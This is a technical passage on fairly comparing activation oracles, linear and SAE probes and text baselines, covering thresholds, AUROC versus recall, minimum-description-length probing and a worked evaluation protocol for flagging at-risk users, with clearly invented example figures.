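Poor settings can also lower an activation reader's score. In a sweep on Qwen3-8B, *Building Better Activation Oracles* found that taking activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18, the middle of the network, raised the average benchmark score by 0.025. Using layers 21 to 25 together raised it by about 0.05. A probe whose developers can choose any layer has an unfair advantage over an oracle fixed at the middle one.

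Two methods can get the same score with different amounts of effort. They tied in the auditing game about harmful advice, but the earlier activation-based method needed about 100 trial runs to set the strength of an intervention, while Karvonen and colleagues used one question for the oracle and never revised it. A practical rule is to allow each method the same number of validation runs and count the validation labels toward its label budget.

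### Accuracy, AUROC and false alarms

A probe gets its threshold from labelled data, so scoring an oracle at its default threshold compares a tuned method with an untuned one. The original oracle's accuracy on sycophancy was only 0.50, although its AUROC was 0.83. *Building Better Activation Oracles* explains that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question, but give "Yes" a relatively higher score when it is correct. Suppose the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" is −1 and −2 for two positives, and −4 and −5 for two negatives. All four differences are below 0, so every answer is "No" and the accuracy is 50%, but a threshold of −3 would classify all four correctly.

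The same paper attributes the near-chance sycophancy results of Jakkli and colleagues largely to this artefact, but that can't be the whole explanation, because *Current activation oracles are hard to use* already reports AUROCs, and they are only about 0.55 to 0.60. The test used ten prompts with a hint about the user's preference and ten without. If each prompt counts once, the standard error is about 0.13, so the results are too noisy to settle the matter. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers measured this on the probe's training data and warn that it is probably too high.

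AUROC can hide a failure among the highest-scoring harmless messages, as with the emergency-exit message. If 2% of harmless messages outscore every message from a user at risk, and the other 98% score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.98, but the recall at a false-positive rate of 1% is zero. Researchers should report recall at the false-positive rate that the service can tolerate, and use AUROC to check whether a bad result comes from the ranking or only from the threshold.

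### Baselines

A high score under fair conditions can still have an uninteresting explanation. Each baseline below tests one of these explanations.

| Baseline | What it receives | Explanation that a clear win over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The target model, asked directly | Transcript and question | The target would have given the answer if asked |
| A stronger text reader | All text up to the last activation | This reader could have got the answer from the text |
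| A small classifier trained on text | The same labels, with word counts | The labels and the choice of words are enough |
| The activation reader, with activations removed | The question alone | The reader answers from its own knowledge or habits |
| The activation reader, with activations swapped | Activations over the same words in another context | The reader only reconstructs nearby words |

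Asking the model directly is easy and sometimes enough. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect made-up facts from a single activation, but simple prompting also did well in an informal test. The small text classifier is a check specifically on the probe, like the word-frequency classifier in the tests by Ivanova and colleagues.

Removing the activations is most useful as a baseline for questions about facts. When Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles gave comparable or better answers without activations. The baseline is uninformative for a yes/no question asked in the same words about every message, because without activations the reader gets nearly the same prompt each time and can't rank the messages.

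Swapping the phrases is the stricter test. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B either a complete problem or a version missing a necessary fact, and had an oracle read neutral phrases in Qwen's reasoning. The oracle flagged missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems and 78% of those from incomplete ones. This apparent weak signal disappeared when they ran Qwen on the incomplete problems but replaced the phrases with the exact words from the complete ones. The rate fell to 57%, and the oracle's output matched its output for the complete problem in 53 of 54 cases.

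The apparent signal therefore came from the words, but the activations over those words may still have contained information a better reader could have used. Training a probe on the same positions would help to test this.

### SAE probes against a full toolkit

Kantamneni and colleagues applied these principles most thoroughly, but to the narrower question of whether SAE features make better probes. They collected 113 yes/no datasets on subjects from grammar to front-page headlines and used activations from Gemma-2-9B, then repeated the main results on Llama-3.1-8B. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They chose the settings for each method from ten options.

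"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" uses a "quiver of arrows" approach to test whether adding SAE probes to a toolkit improves the result for someone who picks the best tool for each dataset using validation data. The invented AUROCs below show why it matters how the tool is picked.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, validation | Logistic regression, test | SAE probe, validation | SAE probe, test |
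|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Without the SAE probe, the average test score is 0.865. With it, a user picks the SAE probe for dataset A and logistic regression for dataset B, and the average falls to 0.855. If researchers picked the method with the best test score on each dataset, the average would rise to 0.875, and the SAE probe would seem to have helped. A real user can't choose this way because they don't know the test scores in advance.

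The researchers expected SAE probes to help most under difficult conditions, so they varied the data:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Imbalanced data | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful gain |
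| Noisy labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Eight datasets, for example with translated texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

With noisy or shifted data, the validation set no longer resembles the test set, so choosing by validation score would be unreliable. They instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In one of the shifted datasets, an SAE feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

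An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to explain it. Their own SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. When they took each feature's highest value over all tokens, as the earlier study had done, this rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added an attention probe, which reads all the tokens, to the ordinary methods, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their apparent advantage had come from reading more tokens. The percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, so even the remaining advantage may be partly luck.

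Tillman and Mossing found that SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on GPT-4o. Their ordinary probes used the last token, the highest value of each entry, or the mean, so this result may have the same weakness.

The features still had some practical uses. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that many labels were wrong. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on them. The two were about equally accurate on the whole test set.

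*Pando*, a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods, offers further evidence that baselines are hard to beat. It tested at least five variants of SAE-based methods, and none outperformed methods that use no internals. Gradient methods, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, did outperform those baselines, so the negative results on SAEs don't extend to every use of a model's internals.

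### Scoring accuracy and data need together

Two learning curves can cross, which makes it hard to say which probe is better overall. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) turns each curve into one number. In its setup, Alice has activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

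In their online code, Alice sends the first block of t₁ labels without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label if there are K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels:

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yⱼ | xⱼ)

The sum runs over the labels after the first block, and p(yⱼ | xⱼ) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the true label yⱼ. A label adds almost no bits if the probe is confidently right and many bits if it is confidently wrong. The total is small only if the probe becomes accurate after few labels.

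The table gives invented bits per label for a concept with two classes. A prompted reader needs no training, so its rate stays constant.

| Messages | Linear probe | Attention probe | Prompted reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 51–100 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 101–200 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 201–400 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 401–800 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| **Total bits for 400 messages** | 210 | 235 | 200 |
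| **Total bits for 800 messages** | 362 | 335 | 400 |

The attention probe has the longest code for the first 400 messages because it learned slowly, even though it is already the most accurate on messages 201 to 400. For 800 messages, its code is the shortest and the prompted reader's is the longest. The ranking therefore depends on dataset size, which researchers should set to the number of labels a team could realistically collect.

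Voita and Titov tested this on ELMo with the same real and random part-of-speech tags as Hewitt and Liang. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural-network probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the code for the random tags was much longer (302,000 bits compared with 173,000) because the probe needed far more examples to learn them. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten versions of the probe, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten.

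The method is still used, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), but it has two drawbacks for comparisons with general-purpose readers. It penalises badly calibrated probabilities, so a reader that ranks messages well but defaults to "No" would get a long code. It also doesn't account for compute or any labels in the reader's earlier training.

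### A protocol for one concept

Suppose a team wants to compare methods for the question "is this user at risk of serious harm?". It could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the question.** The team writes a definition with borderline cases, and two people label every test message without seeing any method's output.
2. **Split by source and model.** The team collects messages from five sources. It divides three of them into training, validation and test data, and keeps two for a test on new sources. Messages from one conversation stay together. If the labels describe a model's behaviour, so do all examples from one fine-tuned copy.
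3. **Set three label budgets.** Each method gets 20, 200 or 2,000 labels for everything, including training and the choice of prompts and layers. The team repeats the smallest budget with 20 random draws, because a probe's accuracy will vary a lot from one draw to another.
4. **Set two compute budgets.** A method may add 10% or 200% of the compute that the target model uses to read the message. With a 60-token message and 40 tokens of instructions, the larger budget lets a reader of the target's size check everything, and the smaller one lets it check about one message in twenty.
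5. **Set thresholds without labels.** Twenty labels can't locate a false-positive rate of 1%. The team instead takes 10,000 unlabelled messages from ordinary traffic and sets each threshold to flag the top 1%. This is close to the intended rate if only one user in a thousand is at risk.
6. **Test once.** Each test set has 400 positives and 10,000 negatives. The team reports the actual false-positive rate alongside recall.

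The split between training and test data matters because a probe can learn to recognise the source of an example. For their factual questions, Tillman and Mossing kept all answers to a question on one side of the split. Those answers shared a label, so a probe that had seen the question in training could have scored well by recognising it. The near-perfect probes in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* may likewise have recognised individual fine-tuned copies.

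Length can also predict the label. If at-risk users tend to write longer messages, the team can balance positives and negatives within each length band, as Ivanova and colleagues did with 500-token bands.

The results might look like this. All figures in the table are invented and show recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Compute budget | 20 labels | 200 labels | 2,000 labels | 2,000 labels, new sources |
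|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 10% | 9% | 21% | 33% | 14% |
| Linear probe | 10% | 20% | 42% | 56% | 37% |
| Probe, then target asked about the top 5% | 10% | 31% | 52% | 62% | 47% |
| Target asked directly | 200% | 54% | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Activation Oracle | 200% | 44% | 47% | 49% | 43% |
| Stronger text reader | Reference only | 66% | 67% | 69% | 65% |

With 400 positives, the 95% intervals are at most about 5 points either side. The small-budget system with 2,000 labels catches 62%, compared with 57% for the target asked directly, so their intervals overlap. But both methods judged the same 400 people, and the team should compare them case by case. If the combined system alone catches 60 people and the target alone catches 40, the standard error of the difference is

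√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 9.9 points, so it barely excludes zero. Treating the two results as independent would give −1.8 to 11.8. Both calculations assume that the 400 people are independent. If several messages come from one conversation, the team should resample whole conversations when computing the interval. Two new sources are too few to estimate how much results vary between sources, so the team should also report each source separately.

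In this invented case, the team should ask the target directly if it has 20 labels and the larger compute budget. With 2,000 labels, the combined system does better on familiar sources with a fraction of the compute, but worse on new ones. The oracle never does better than asking the target directly, so the team has no reason to use it for this concept. The stronger text reader's results show that the messages contain evidence the other methods miss.

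### What the protocol can't equalise

This protocol favours the probe in one respect, because it starts with a concept that has already been named and labelled. A team that doesn't know what it is looking for can't run the comparison. Scoring only yes/no answers also ignores anything else in the language model's output. For the paracetamol message, a language model that answers "at risk because the cold and flu sachets may contain the same medicine" gets the same point as a probe that scores 0.74, but its answer also gives a human reviewer a reason to check.

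Grading open answers brings back some of that value but makes the score less reliable. When Jakkli and colleagues had Claude Opus judge an oracle's answers about 33 chains of thought, it classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that such judges are noisy and recommends that people also inspect the answers. An explanation can also mislead a reviewer by being fluent, which a bare score can't do.

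A team could measure the practical value of each method by giving some reviewers the probe's scores and others the reader's explanations, then counting how many cases each group resolves correctly per hour. This would reflect both the time good explanations save and the time invented ones waste. The result would still depend on the reviewers' expertise, and two teams with the same figures could choose different methods if one cared more about avoiding missed cases and the other about saving reviewers' time.
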